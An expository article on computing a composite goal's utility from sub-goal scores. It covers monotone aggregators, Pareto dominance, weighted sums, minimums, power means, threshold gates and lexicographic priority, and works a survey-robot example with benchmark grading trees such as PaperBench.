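# Computing a composite goal's utility from its sub-goals: when monotone aggregation preserves ranking and where it fails

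## What is a goal hierarchy, and what does it mean to score a composite goal?

A goal hierarchy describes a large goal in terms of smaller ones. Planners, engineers and designers of artificial agents use such hierarchies because the parts of a large goal are often easier to judge than the whole. An agent scores each option on the small goals, then combines those scores level by level into a single number, the option's utility for the large goal. It ranks its options by this utility.

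A robot might have the goal "survey the site", which consists of two sub-goals, "science" and "return". "Science" in turn consists of "map" and "sample". "Survey the site" is the root of the hierarchy. "Map", "sample" and "return" are its leaves, which have no sub-goals and which the designer scores directly. "Science" and "survey the site" are composite goals, whose scores the robot has to compute. This example is simple but plausible. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) traces oversubscription planning, a branch of automated planning, to NASA missions such as science experiments for a Mars rover, where several goals compete for limited resources.

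Some accounts extend the hierarchy down to actions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), for example, puts abstract goals at the top, more specific sub-goals in the middle and executable actions at the bottom. For scoring, the hierarchy can stop at the lowest goals that receive a score.

The robot's hierarchy is a tree because every sub-goal has exactly one parent, but many real hierarchies are not trees. If the robot's photographs are used both to make the map and to choose samples, "take photographs" has two parents, and its score affects the root's score through both. The general form is therefore a directed graph without cycles. Cycles are ruled out because the agent computes scores from the leaves upward, and a goal that was indirectly its own sub-goal would need its own score as an input.

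An aggregator is a function that turns the utilities of a goal's sub-goals into the utility of that goal. The robot needs two of them, *f* for science and *g* for the root:

*u*(science) = *f*(*u*(map), *u*(sample))

*u*(survey) = *g*(*u*(science), *u*(return))

Each *u* is a number from 0 (nothing achieved) to 1 (complete success). The functions *f* and *g* could be averages, products, minimums or something more elaborate.

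An aggregator is monotone if its value never falls when one input rises and the others stay fixed. Equivalently, if *xᵢ* ≤ *yᵢ* for every sub-goal *i*, then *A*(*x*) ≤ *A*(*y*). *Aggregation functions on n-dimensional ordered vectors equipped with an admissible order* (2021) includes this condition in the definition of an aggregation function. A strictly monotone aggregator, such as an average with positive weights, always rises when one input rises and the others stay fixed. The minimum is monotone but not strictly monotone. If a robot scores 0.9 on mapping and 0.3 on sampling, the minimum is 0.3, and it stays at 0.3 when the robot maps the rest of the site. The minimum does rise when all its inputs rise together, a property that *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) calls "unanimously increasing". All of this assumes that a higher score is better on every leaf, so a designer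 who cares about fuel should score fuel saved, not fuel burned.

### Goals as preferences, other things being equal

Early AI planning did not score goals. It treated a goal as a condition on the state of the world, which a plan either achieved or failed to achieve. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, objected that this yes-or-no view gives an agent no basis for choosing between two plans that both succeed, and no guidance when no plan can succeed. They proposed to explain goals in terms of preferences over outcomes.

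We cannot define having a goal as preferring every outcome in which the goal holds to every outcome in which it does not. Wellman and Doyle illustrate this with a standard example from AI planning, a hungry monkey that wants bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good the bananas are and whether the monkey slipped on a peel along the way. Many of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than many outcomes without bananas.

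Wellman and Doyle define a goal by comparing outcomes with other things equal. Split the description of an outcome into the goal proposition γ and everything else, β. Then γ is a goal if, for every value of β, the outcome (γ, β) is at least as good as the outcome (not-γ, β), provided both can occur. It is a strict goal if the preference is strict for at least one β. A person may therefore be indifferent to a goal in some circumstances, but may never prefer its opposite. Wearing a raincoat is not a goal under this definition, because a person prefers to wear one when out in the rain and prefers not to otherwise. Being dry comes closer to what the person actually wants. Wellman and Doyle also show that whether a proposition is a goal can depend on how one divides the outcome into attributes.

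Suppose a composite goal's utility depends only on which of its sub-goals hold, and every combination of them is possible. Then the sub-goals are all goals in Wellman and Doyle's sense exactly when the aggregator is monotone.

Given a set of goals, they call one outcome goal-preferred to another if it satisfies every goal that the other satisfies and the two agree on everything the goals leave out. This ordering is partial because it doesn't rank two outcomes when one satisfies only the first goal and the other satisfies only the second. Goals alone therefore don't determine what the agent should do. The agent also needs to know how strongly it prefers each goal and how the goals interact, and an aggregator is one way to supply that information.

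The other result is that γ is not necessarily a goal just because "γ and γ′" is one. A patient who wants an operation wants the incision and the repair together, and would be worse off with the incision alone. A designer who splits a worthwhile goal into sub-goals and rewards each separately therefore has to check that each is worth having by itself.

### Partial satisfaction and the meaning of the numbers

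Wellman and Doyle's goals still either hold or fail, but Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, allowed goals to be partly satisfied. They had surveyed three AI planning conferences of the 1990s and found that 55 of the 67 papers with planning algorithms judged a plan only by whether it reached its goal. Such a planner cannot represent an errand like "bring these three library books, and if one is out, bring the other two". They also showed that maximising the probability of reaching the goal agrees with maximising expected utility only if utility has one constant high value where the goal holds and one constant low value where it does not.

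In Haddawy and Hanks's model, each top-level goal has its own utility function, another function covers resources such as time and fuel, and a top-level function combines them all. In one of their examples, the goal of having block B on top of a red block scores 1 if B is on a red block, 0.7 if it is on a block of another colour, and 0 if it is on no block. Other goals allow no partial credit. A truck that must be loaded and fuelled by 7 a.m. is worth nothing if it is only loaded or only fuelled, so they treat loading and fuelling as interacting components of one goal. They want the worth of each top-level goal not to depend on how far the others succeed. Under that assumption, a planner can reject one plan in favour of another by showing that it does worse on each goal and on resources, without working out every possible outcome.

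A score of 0.7 means nothing on its own. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a utility number has meaning only through the preference order it refers to, and that two different utility functions mean the same thing when they refer to the same order. How much a utility function can change without changing its meaning depends on what the agent is ranking.

If the agent ranks only outcomes that are certain, utility is ordinal, which means that only the order of the numbers matters. Suppose a poor, a fair and a good survey have utilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Squaring them gives 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which express the same preferences. If the agent also ranks gambles by their expected utility, the spacing matters too, and utility is cardinal. With the original utilities, an even chance of a poor or a good survey has an expected utility of 0.45, so the agent prefers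 a certain fair survey at 0.5. With the squared utilities, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.325 and the fair survey has 0.25, so the agent prefers the gamble. To preserve preferences over gambles, a cardinal utility function can be rescaled only by multiplying it by a positive constant and adding a constant. Haddawy and Hanks call a function that ranks certain outcomes a value function and one that ranks gambles a utility function.

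Aggregation can make the spacing between scores matter even when nothing is uncertain, because an average lets a difference on one leaf offset a difference on another. A designer who squares the mapping scores and leaves the sampling scores alone may change which plan has the highest average, even though the plans' ranking on mapping stays the same.

### Three links that go by the name of dependency

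People say that a goal "depends on" its sub-goals in at least three senses, and an aggregator handles them quite differently.

In one sense, a sub-goal is part of the larger goal, as mapping is part of doing science at the site. A summary of the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's work, *value focused thinking a chapter by chapter summary*, gives the example of minimising child casualties in car accidents, which matters because it is part of minimising human casualties. An aggregator represents this relation directly, since its inputs are the parts and its output is the whole.

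A charged battery, by contrast, is only a means to mapping, sampling and getting home, and is otherwise worth nothing to the mission. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney illustrates the distinction with an oil pipeline. Following safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents, which helps avoid deaths and environmental damage. He argues that only objectives that matter in themselves belong in the evaluation, and that scoring the means alongside the ends counts the same benefit twice. If the robot's designer added "battery charged" as a fourth leaf, a plan would earn credit for the charge and again for the mapping that the charge made possible. Means belong in the prediction of what each plan will achieve, which is used to set the leaf scores. A strict prerequisite, without which some other achievement is worthless, can also enter the aggregator as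 a gate, a rule that cancels credit unless a condition is met.

Sub-goals can also be ordered in time. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) distinguishes necessary orders from reasonable ones. A necessary order reflects a prerequisite, such as a gripper having to hold a block just before stacking it. A reasonable order saves work but involves no prerequisite. If the task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C, the gripper can put A on B first, but it will have to take A off again to move B, so putting B on C first is reasonable.

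An aggregator takes only the sub-goals' scores as inputs, so two runs with the same scores receive the same utility even if the agent achieved the sub-goals in a different order. The designer can instead make a leaf's score depend on time. Haddawy and Hanks do this with deadline goals, in which a delivery after the deadline earns less credit the later it comes. A leaf for fuel or time can likewise account for wasted effort. The designer can also define the goal over the whole course of events. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines composite goals in a temporal logic, which can require one sub-goal to come before the next or accept any one of several alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The logic captures the order of the steps,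 but a course of events either satisfies the goal or does not, with no partial credit.

Software engineers also distinguish between these links. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) uses the i\* notation, which has separate links for breaking a goal into parts, for means to an end, and for contributions to qualities such as security. It uses "dependency" only for relations between actors, such as a user who relies on an agent. Planning researchers use the word differently. In *Handling Goal Utility Dependencies in a Satisfiability Framework*, Russell and Holden define a dependency as a case where the utility of achieving one goal depends on which others the agent achieves with it.

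### Four plans for the robot

The survey robot has four plans to choose from, with these leaf scores:

| Plan | Map | Sample | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Plan A maps most of the site but takes few samples. Plan B splits its effort evenly, and plan C does the same a little less well. Plan D completes all the science but does poorly on the return trip.

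One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every sub-goal and better on at least one. Plan B dominates plan C, with 0.6 against 0.5 on mapping, 0.6 against 0.5 on sampling and 0.8 against 0.7 on return. There is no dominance between any other pair of plans. D scores higher than the other three on mapping and sampling but lower on return, and A scores higher than B and C on mapping but lower on sampling. The Pareto front, the set of feasible options that no other feasible option dominates, therefore consists of A, B and D.

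Dominance is the graded version of Wellman and Doyle's goal preference. It compares mapping scores only with mapping scores and return scores only with return scores, so it needs only ordinal utilities, and rescaling a leaf's scores doesn't affect it as long as their order stays the same. But it leaves five of the six pairs of plans unranked. To choose among A, B and D, someone has to decide how much mapping a given amount of sampling is worth, and how much science would justify a poor return.

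## Which rules turn sub-goal scores into one score?

Dominance does not determine which of plans A, B and D to choose. An aggregator does, by setting how much a good score on one sub-goal makes up for a poor score on another (compensation). The table lists the main rules. The scores *x*₁, …, *xₙ* lie between 0 and 1, and the weights *w*₁, …, *wₙ* are positive and add up to 1.

| Rule | Result | Strictly monotone? | Compensation |
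|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ* | Yes | Full, at a constant rate |
| Minimum | The lowest score | No | None |
| Maximum | The highest score | No | One high score makes up for all the others |
| Product | *x*₁ × … × *xₙ* | Only while every score is above 0 | Partial, and none for a score of 0 |
| Power mean | (*w*₁*x*₁ᵖ + … + *wₙxₙ*ᵖ)^(1/*p*) | Yes if *p* > 0; otherwise only while every score is above 0 | Increases with *p* |
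| Threshold gate | 0 if a required score is too low, otherwise an average of the rest | No | None for the required score, full among the rest |
| Lexicographic priority | A ranking by the most important sub-goal, with ties broken by the next | Yes: any improvement moves an option up | None for a more important sub-goal |

### Sums, minimums and maximums

A weighted sum trades sub-goals off against each other at a constant rate. If science has a weight of 0.6 and return has a weight of 0.4, losing 0.1 on science lowers the total by 0.06, and gaining 0.15 on return makes up for it, however good or bad the two scores already are. An option can therefore fail badly on one sub-goal and still score well overall.

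The minimum suits a goal whose parts are all needed, such as a chain of steps that is only as good as its weakest step. The maximum suits a goal that can be achieved in more than one way. If the robot can send its data through a satellite or directly to Earth, one working link is enough. *Aggregation functions for decision making* calls an aggregator conjunctive if its value never exceeds the lowest input, like a logical "and", and disjunctive if its value never falls below the highest input, like a logical "or". Means lie between these limits, where good and bad scores offset one another.

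*Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2009) applies sums and maximums to goals that either hold or fail. Each goal is a logical formula with a weight, and a collection of such goals is a goalbase. Under the sum rule, the goal "map and sample" with weight 4 adds 4 to the utility of every outcome in which the robot does both.

Because the goals can be combinations, even a plain sum can express diminishing returns. Suppose a robot can visit three sites. Its goalbase gives weight 2 to visiting at least one site, weight 1 to each of the three pairs, and weight −2 to visiting all three. Visiting one site is then worth 2, and visiting two or three is worth 3. Weights on the individual sites alone could not produce this pattern, since each site would add a fixed amount.

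A goalbase that uses the maximum instead of the sum corresponds to a type of bid used in auctions of several goods, in which a set of goods is worth the highest price the bidder has attached to any bundle within it. Goalbases are useful because listing a value for every combination soon becomes impractical. *More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Uckelman, 2009) gives the example of a basket with ten pieces of fruit, which allows 1,023 different non-empty collections.

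### Products and power means

When sub-goal scores are multiplied, the total changes in proportion to each score. Doubling plan D's return score from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles its total, while its mapping and sampling scores cannot be improved. The product also shrinks as sub-goals with scores below 1 are added. For example, ten scores of 0.9 multiply to about 0.35. The geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores, removes this effect and ranks options in the same order as the product when they all have the same leaf sub-goals.

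*ARA* (2026), which describes an automated check of whether scientific papers can be reproduced, takes the geometric mean of two scores, one for how fully a paper describes its workflow and one for how well the workflow's parts connect. The stated reason is that strength on one should not compensate for weakness on the other. But the geometric mean only limits this compensation, unless one score is 0, which makes the result 0. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6, the same as two scores of 0.6. A designer who wants no compensation needs to use the minimum instead.

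Power means connect these rules through one parameter, *p*. At *p* = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, the maximum as *p* grows without limit, and the minimum as *p* falls without limit. For positive scores that are not all equal, a higher *p* gives a higher result.

For example, on the robot's science goal, Plan B scores 0.6 on both mapping and sampling, so with equal weights its science score is 0.6 for every *p*. Plan A scores 0.9 and 0.3, and its science score is 0.67 at *p* = 2, 0.60 at *p* = 1, 0.52 for the geometric mean and 0.45 at *p* = −1. The uneven plan therefore scores higher on science than Plan B if *p* is above 1 and lower if *p* is below 1.

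### Threshold gates

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web research tasks, uses gates throughout its trees of grading criteria, which have 50 nodes on average and 603 at most. It marks some criteria as critical. If any critical child of a node scores below 1, the node scores 0. Otherwise, the node's score is the average of its non-critical children's scores, or 1 if it has no non-critical children.

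One task is to find five pieces of furniture within a budget. Each suitable piece earns partial credit, but a wardrobe that fails just one requirement earns nothing, and exceeding the budget cancels the credit for the furniture.

Suppose the survey robot's designer gives a plan 0 if its return score is below 0.5 and otherwise averages its mapping and sampling scores. Plans A and B score 0.6, C scores 0.5 and D scores 0. If D's return score rose to 0.49, its total would still be 0, but at 0.5 its total would jump to 1. The rule is monotone, but a small error in measuring the return score can move a plan from last place to first.

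*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, replaced this rule with a softer one to give better partial credit. A node whose children are all critical takes their plain average, so passing three of four criteria earns 0.75 where *Mind2Web 2* would give 0. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) scores a delegated subtask as a weighted sum of criteria if the subtask was completed and as 0 if it was not. The paper's reason is that grading the separate criteria of an unfinished attempt would add noise.

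### Lexicographic priority

Lexicographic priority compares plans on the most important sub-goal first and uses the next sub-goal only to break ties. If the robot puts return first, mapping second and sampling third, plans A and B tie for the lead with 0.8 on return, and A ranks first because it maps more. C ranks third and D last. A plan that scores even 0.001 lower on return ranks below the other, however much better it does on mapping and sampling.

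When scores vary continuously, no real-valued utility function can represent this ranking. Take two sub-goals, return *r* and science *s*, each with any value from 0 to 1, and suppose a function *u*(*r*, *s*) did represent the ranking.

1. For each value of *r*, the option (*r*, 1) beats (*r*, 0), so there is a gap between the numbers *u*(*r*, 0) and *u*(*r*, 1).
2. If *r* is less than *r*′, then (*r*′, 0) beats (*r*, 1), so the whole gap for *r*′ lies above the whole gap for *r*. No two gaps overlap.
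3. Every gap contains a rational number, so each value of *r* has a rational number of its own.
4. But there are uncountably many values of *r* and only countably many rational numbers, which is a contradiction.

The problem does not arise when scores can take only finitely many values. If all scores are multiples of 0.1, weights of 121 for return, 11 for mapping and 1 for sampling reproduce the lexicographic ranking exactly. A 0.1 increase in the return score adds 12.1 to the total, while mapping and sampling together can add at most 12.

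Agent programmers often apply priorities to goals that either hold or fail, which also avoids the problem. Khan and Lespérance's *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change* describes an agent that wants, in order of priority, to be always rich, to get a PhD eventually and to be always happy. It knows that the PhD is incompatible with each of the other two. The agent starts with every future it considers possible and keeps those in which it is always rich. None of these includes a PhD, so it skips that goal and keeps the futures in which it is also happy. It therefore pursues wealth and happiness, while the PhD stays on its list as an inactive goal that may become active again if the goals that block it become impossible.

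This procedure gives the same result as a goalbase with weights 4, 2 and 1, since each weight exceeds the sum of all the weights below it. Uckelman and colleagues also mention a different method, which ranks outcomes only by the most important goal they violate. By that method, being rich and happy is no better than being rich and unhappy, because the most important goal that both outcomes violate is the PhD.

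### The four plans under four rules

The table shows the robot's plans scored under four of the rules. The flat mean averages the three leaves. The nested mean averages mapping and sampling into a science score, then averages that score with return.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat mean | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.733 |
| Nested mean | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
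| Product | 0.216 | 0.288 | 0.175 | 0.200 |

Plan D is best under the flat mean and worst under the minimum. Plan A beats C under three rules but loses to it under the minimum. B above C is the only ranking of two plans that holds in every row, and B dominates C. B also ranks above C under the maximum, the gate and the lexicographic order used above.

### Weights hidden in the tree

The flat and nested means use the same leaf scores and equal weights at every step, but they give different results for D. In the flat mean, each leaf has a weight of 1/3. In the nested mean, return has a weight of 1/2, while mapping and sampling have 1/4 each. D's poor return score therefore lowers its nested mean more than its flat mean.

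In a tree of weighted sums, a leaf's effective weight is the product of the weights along its path from the root. If a leaf has several paths from the root, its effective weight is the sum of their products. Adding photography as a third leaf under science would lower the weights of mapping and sampling from 1/4 to 1/6 in the nested mean and leave return at 1/2. In the flat mean, it would lower the weights of mapping, sampling and return from 1/3 to 1/4.

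*RubricsTree* (2026), a system for grading AI health assistants, divides each node's weight equally among its children to avoid the bias of setting weights by hand. But whoever designs the tree still sets the weights by choosing how to group the criteria. If two parent nodes have equal weight, a criterion with one sibling counts twice as much as a criterion with three.

Nested and flat scoring agree if each group counts in proportion to its size. D's science score is 1.0 and covers two leaves, so counting it twice gives (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.2)/3 = 0.733, the flat mean. The general condition, called decomposability or the replacement axiom, is that replacing every score in a group with the group's mean leaves the overall mean unchanged.

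In 1930, Kolmogorov and Nagumo independently proved which means satisfy this condition. Suppose a family of means, one for each number of inputs, is continuous, strictly monotone, indifferent to the order of the inputs, and returns *x* when every input is *x*. The family is decomposable exactly when it has the form

*M*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) = *f*⁻¹((*f*(*x*₁) + … + *f*(*xₙ*))/*n*)

for some continuous, strictly monotone function *f*. Such a mean is called quasi-arithmetic: transform the scores with *f*, average them, and transform the result back. Taking *f*(*x*) = *x* gives the ordinary average, log *x* the geometric mean and 1/*x* the harmonic mean. Kiss and Shulman (2026), in *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity*, show that continuity need not be assumed, because it follows from the other conditions.

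Hidden weights work the same way for all these means, as long as every node uses the same *f*. The *f*⁻¹ at the end of one level then cancels the *f* at the start of the next, so the root's score is *f*⁻¹(*W*₁*f*(*x*₁) + … + *Wₙf*(*xₙ*)), where each *W* is a leaf's effective weight. If the levels use different means, such as a geometric mean within science and an ordinary average at the root, the functions no longer cancel, and generally no single flat mean gives the same scores.

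The theorem applies only to strictly increasing means, as *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) also points out. This excludes the minimum and maximum, even though both nest. For example, the lowest of several group minimums is the lowest score overall. The median does not nest. Three groups with scores (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) have medians 1, 1 and 0. The median of those medians is 1, but the median of all nine scores is 0.

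### PaperBench, a large weighted tree

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted trees to measure how well AI agents can replicate machine-learning research. An agent receives a paper and must write code that reproduces its results without using the original authors' code. The benchmark covers 20 papers, and its trees have 8,316 leaves in total. A language model marks each leaf pass or fail, and each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. The designers set each node's weight by its importance relative to its siblings, not its difficulty.

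The leaves cover three kinds of achievement: writing the right code, running it, and matching the paper's results. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that matching the results would be enough to establish replication, but they also score the code and its execution so that agents earn credit for partial progress. This departs from Keeney's advice to score only ends. It makes the score more informative about incomplete attempts, but also lets an agent earn points for code that never produces a result. The scores of OpenAI's o1 on a cheaper version that graded only the code correlated weakly with its scores on the full benchmark (*r* = 0.48).

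The best agent in the main 2025 experiment, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people with PhD-level training in machine learning averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. These percentages are the weighted share of criteria met, so a score of 21% does not mean that the agent replicated a fifth of the papers.

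*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) is a separate benchmark from UniPat AI, with 93 tasks from fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. It both adds up the leaf scores using their effective weights and counts the tasks on which this sum exceeds 90%. Across ten combinations of model and software, the average weighted score ranged from 27.53% to 59.08%, but the most successful combination exceeded 90% on only 13 tasks. On 71 of the 93 tasks, no combination exceeded 90%.

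## When does a monotone aggregator preserve the ranking?

The rules compared so far rank the robot's plans differently, although all of them are monotone. Whether a monotone aggregator "preserves the ranking" therefore depends on what the phrase means. If a plan is at least as good as another on every leaf, it is at least as good at the root. But a plan can be better on one sub-goal without being better overall, as with Plan D, which has the best science score of the four but ties for last under the nested mean. Both claims assume that the agent already has a score for every leaf and that outcomes are certain.

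### Dominance passes up the hierarchy

If every aggregator in the hierarchy is monotone and plan *y* scores at least as well as plan *x* on every leaf, then *y* scores at least as well as *x* at the root. The proof is by induction from the leaves up.

1. Give every leaf a height of 0, and give every composite goal a height one greater than that of its highest sub-goal. This is possible because the hierarchy has no cycles.
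2. At height 0, *y* scores at least as well as *x* by assumption.
3. Suppose *y* scores at least as well as *x* on every goal below height *h*. The sub-goals of a goal at height *h* all lie below it, so *y* gives its aggregator inputs that are no lower than those from *x*. The aggregator is monotone, so its output for *y* is no lower either.
4. Repeating step 3 at each height eventually reaches the root.

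The proof doesn't depend on how many parents a sub-goal has, so it covers graphs with shared sub-goals as well as trees. It also allows a different aggregator at every node. But the ranking may not be preserved if even one aggregator is not monotone. Suppose a designer wants to balance mapping and sampling, and so subtracts the difference between their scores from their average. A plan with 0.5 on both then scores 0.5, while a plan with 1.0 on mapping and 0.5 on sampling scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The second plan scores half as much even though it dominates the first.

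One plan can also dominate another on intermediate sub-goals without dominating it on the leaves. Plan A does not dominate plan C on the leaves, because it scores 0.3 on sampling and C scores 0.5. But if the science aggregator is an average, A scores 0.6 on science and 0.8 on return, while C scores 0.5 and 0.7. Every monotone aggregator at the root then ranks A at least as high as C. This result depends on the designer's choice to average within science. With a minimum instead, A would score 0.3 on science and C 0.5, so neither plan would dominate and their ranking would depend on the root aggregator.

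### Where an improvement disappears

The proof guarantees only that the better plan does not score lower. If every aggregator is monotone, and those on at least one path from a leaf to the root are strictly monotone, then raising the leaf's score also raises the root's. Each goal on that path receives at least one higher input and no lower ones, so its score rises too.

Raising one input to a minimum changes the result only if that input is the only lowest one. Suppose the robot finds a plan B′ that scores 0.9 on mapping instead of B's 0.6 and is otherwise the same. B′ dominates B, but the minimum of the three leaves is 0.6 for both, so an agent that breaks ties at random may choose B.

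The minimum still rises when all its inputs rise together. Grabisch, Marichal and colleagues (2010) point out in *Aggregation Functions. Means* that the product of scores from 0 to 1 does too, even though a single score that stays at 0 keeps the product at 0 however much the others improve. A sum capped at 1 may not rise, since raising two scores from 0.6 to 0.8 leaves it at 1. A threshold gate can likewise stay at 0 when a plan improves on every leaf, if the required score remains below the threshold.

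These differences matter when the agent picks the option with the highest score. If the root's score rises with every leaf, the winner is always on the Pareto front, because any option that dominated it would score higher. The same holds when the options are policies. With merely monotone aggregators, a dominated option can tie for first place, but in a finite set at least one of the tied winners is still on the front. Any option that dominates a winner scores at least as high, so it is also a winner. Moving repeatedly from a winner to one that dominates it must eventually end at a winner that no option dominates. A designer who wants to keep the minimum as the aggregator can therefore break its ties with the mean of the leaf scores, which is always higher for the dominating option.

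### Improving one sub-goal with the others fixed

Two plans' ranking on a sub-goal also holds at the root when they score the same on everything else. Plans A and B both score 0.8 on return. If the root's aggregator is strictly monotone, it ranks them in the same order as the science aggregator does, whatever weight it gives to return. With a power mean at the science node, A ranks above B overall if *p* is above 1 and below B if *p* is below 1. If the root's aggregator is monotone but not strictly so, it may tie them but cannot reverse their order.

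In a graph with shared sub-goals, "everything else fixed" must refer to the other leaves. Better photographs may improve both mapping and sampling, so the robot cannot improve the photographs while holding both composite scores fixed. The root's score still rises if the aggregators above the photographs are strictly monotone.

This guarantee does not apply to plans B and D, because D is better on science but worse on return. The root's aggregator increases in both inputs, but that alone doesn't determine which difference has the larger effect on the root's utility.

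### Why monotonicity settles nothing else

If neither of two options dominates the other and their scores differ, positive weights can always put either one ahead. Suppose *x* beats *y* on sub-goal *i* by an amount *d*, and there are *n* sub-goals with scores between 0 and 1. Give each of the other sub-goals a small weight *t*, and give sub-goal *i* the rest, 1 − (*n* − 1)*t*. The lead on *i* then adds (1 − (*n* − 1)*t*)*d* to the difference between the totals, and the other sub-goals can take away at most (*n* − 1)*t*. So *x* comes out ahead whenever

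*t* < *d* / ((*n* − 1)(1 + *d*)).

Since *y* also beats *x* on some sub-goal, the same construction can put *y* ahead.

Plan C, for example, beats A only on sampling, by 0.2, so any *t* below 0.083 puts C ahead when sampling has the largest weight. With *t* = 0.05, sampling has a weight of 0.9, and C scores 0.51 against 0.355 for A. If mapping has the 0.9 weight instead, A scores 0.865 and C still scores 0.51.

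One option therefore dominates another exactly when every strictly monotone rule scores it higher. The robot's plans show how much freedom this leaves. Positive weights can produce all six possible orders of A, B and D, the plans on the Pareto front:

| Weights (map, sample, return) | A | B | C | D | Order of A, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.780 | 0.720 | 0.620 | 0.520 | A, B, D |
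| 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.810 | 0.660 | 0.560 | 0.760 | A, D, B |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.660 | 0.720 | 0.620 | 0.520 | B, A, D |
| 0.15, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.590 | 0.640 | B, D, A |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.700 | 0.640 | 0.540 | 0.840 | D, A, B |
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.580 | 0.640 | 0.540 | 0.840 | D, B, A |

B beats C in every row, as dominance requires.

Wellman and Doyle proved a similar result for goals that either hold or fail. If every combination of attributes is possible, one outcome is goal-preferred to another exactly when it is preferred under every preference order compatible with the goals. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-free utility theory*, generalises the idea to any finite set of options, where an incomplete preference order consists of exactly the rankings shared by all the utility functions that respect it.

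Weighted sums cannot produce every order of three or more options. For example, three options might score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on two sub-goals. If the weights sum to 1, at least one weight is 0.5 or more, so one of the uneven options scores at least 0.5 and the balanced option, which scores 0.4, never comes first. Some other strictly monotone rules do put it first. One such rule, the minimum plus a tenth of the sum, gives it 0.48 and the other two 0.1.

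This is an instance of a general theorem from *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*. If no option in a set dominates another, any bounded scores for those options fit some rule that is strictly increasing in every sub-goal. So a designer can rank the options on a Pareto front in any order and find a strictly monotone rule that produces that ranking. *Extending Utility Representations of Partial Orders* gives the exact condition for such a rule to exist, and every finite set of options meets it.

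### Narrowing the choice without exact weights

A designer who knows something about the weights, but not their exact values, can sometimes rank options that dominance alone cannot. *Preference Assessment by Imprecise Ratio Statements* describes a method called PAIRS, in which a decision maker gives ranges for the relative importance of attributes in a hierarchy. Linear programming then finds the range of possible values for each option and identifies the options that beat others throughout the permitted ranges.

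Suppose the robot's designer is sure only that return should weigh at least as much as mapping and sampling together. Write *m*, *s* and *r* for the three weights, which add up to 1, so that *r* is at least 0.5. The difference between the totals of B and D is

0.6*r* − 0.4(*m* + *s*) = *r* − 0.4,

which is at least 0.1. B therefore beats D under all the permitted weights. C scores at least as well as D, since their difference is 0.5(*r* − *m* − *s*). The position of A is still open. If mapping had almost no weight and sampling had almost half, A would fall below both C and D.

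If the designer adds that mapping should weigh at least as much as sampling, A scores at least as well as B, because A's score minus B's is 0.3(*m* − *s*). The ranking is now A, B, C, D, with possible ties between A and B and between C and D. The designer reached this order with two rough judgements, without fixing any weight. *Preference Programming* describes the general process, in which incomplete information about weights and scores may leave a ranking incomplete, and further preference statements can complete it.

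In *Multiple Criteria Hierarchy Process in Robust Ordinal Regression*, Corrente and Greco (2012) apply this approach at every level of a hierarchy. They call a preference necessary if it holds for all compatible sets of parameters and possible if it holds for at least one. A designer can therefore find that one plan is necessarily better on science even though its overall position is uncertain.

### When two rules give the same ranking

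Two rules *U* and *V* give the same ranking of a set of options if and only if *V* = *h*(*U*) for some strictly increasing function *h*. If the rankings are the same, options that tie under *U* also tie under *V*, so each *U* score corresponds to a single *V* score, and higher *U* scores correspond to higher *V* scores. This correspondence is *h*. Conversely, applying a strictly increasing function to a list of numbers never changes their order.

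The product and the geometric mean rank plans the same way, but the ordinary and geometric means can rank them differently. For example, plans A and B tie on science under the ordinary mean but not under the geometric mean.

Transforming the root's score therefore preserves the ranking, but transforming a sub-goal's score can change it. Suppose the designer squares the science score before averaging it with return. The ranking on science stays the same, but the overall scores become 0.58 for A and B, 0.475 for C and 0.60 for D, which moves D from a tie for last place to first. Ranking the plans correctly on every sub-goal therefore doesn't guarantee the correct ranking at the root.

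### How much error a ranking can tolerate

Leaf scores are often estimates, and errors in them can reverse a ranking. Suppose each leaf score is off by at most *e*, and the root's score changes by at most *L* times the largest change in any leaf. Each option's root score is then off by at most *Le*, so the estimated gap between two options differs from the true gap by at most 2*Le*. If the true gap is more than 2*Le*, the estimated scores are in the right order. The agent sees only the estimated gap, but if that gap is more than 2*Le*, the option with the higher estimated score is truly better.

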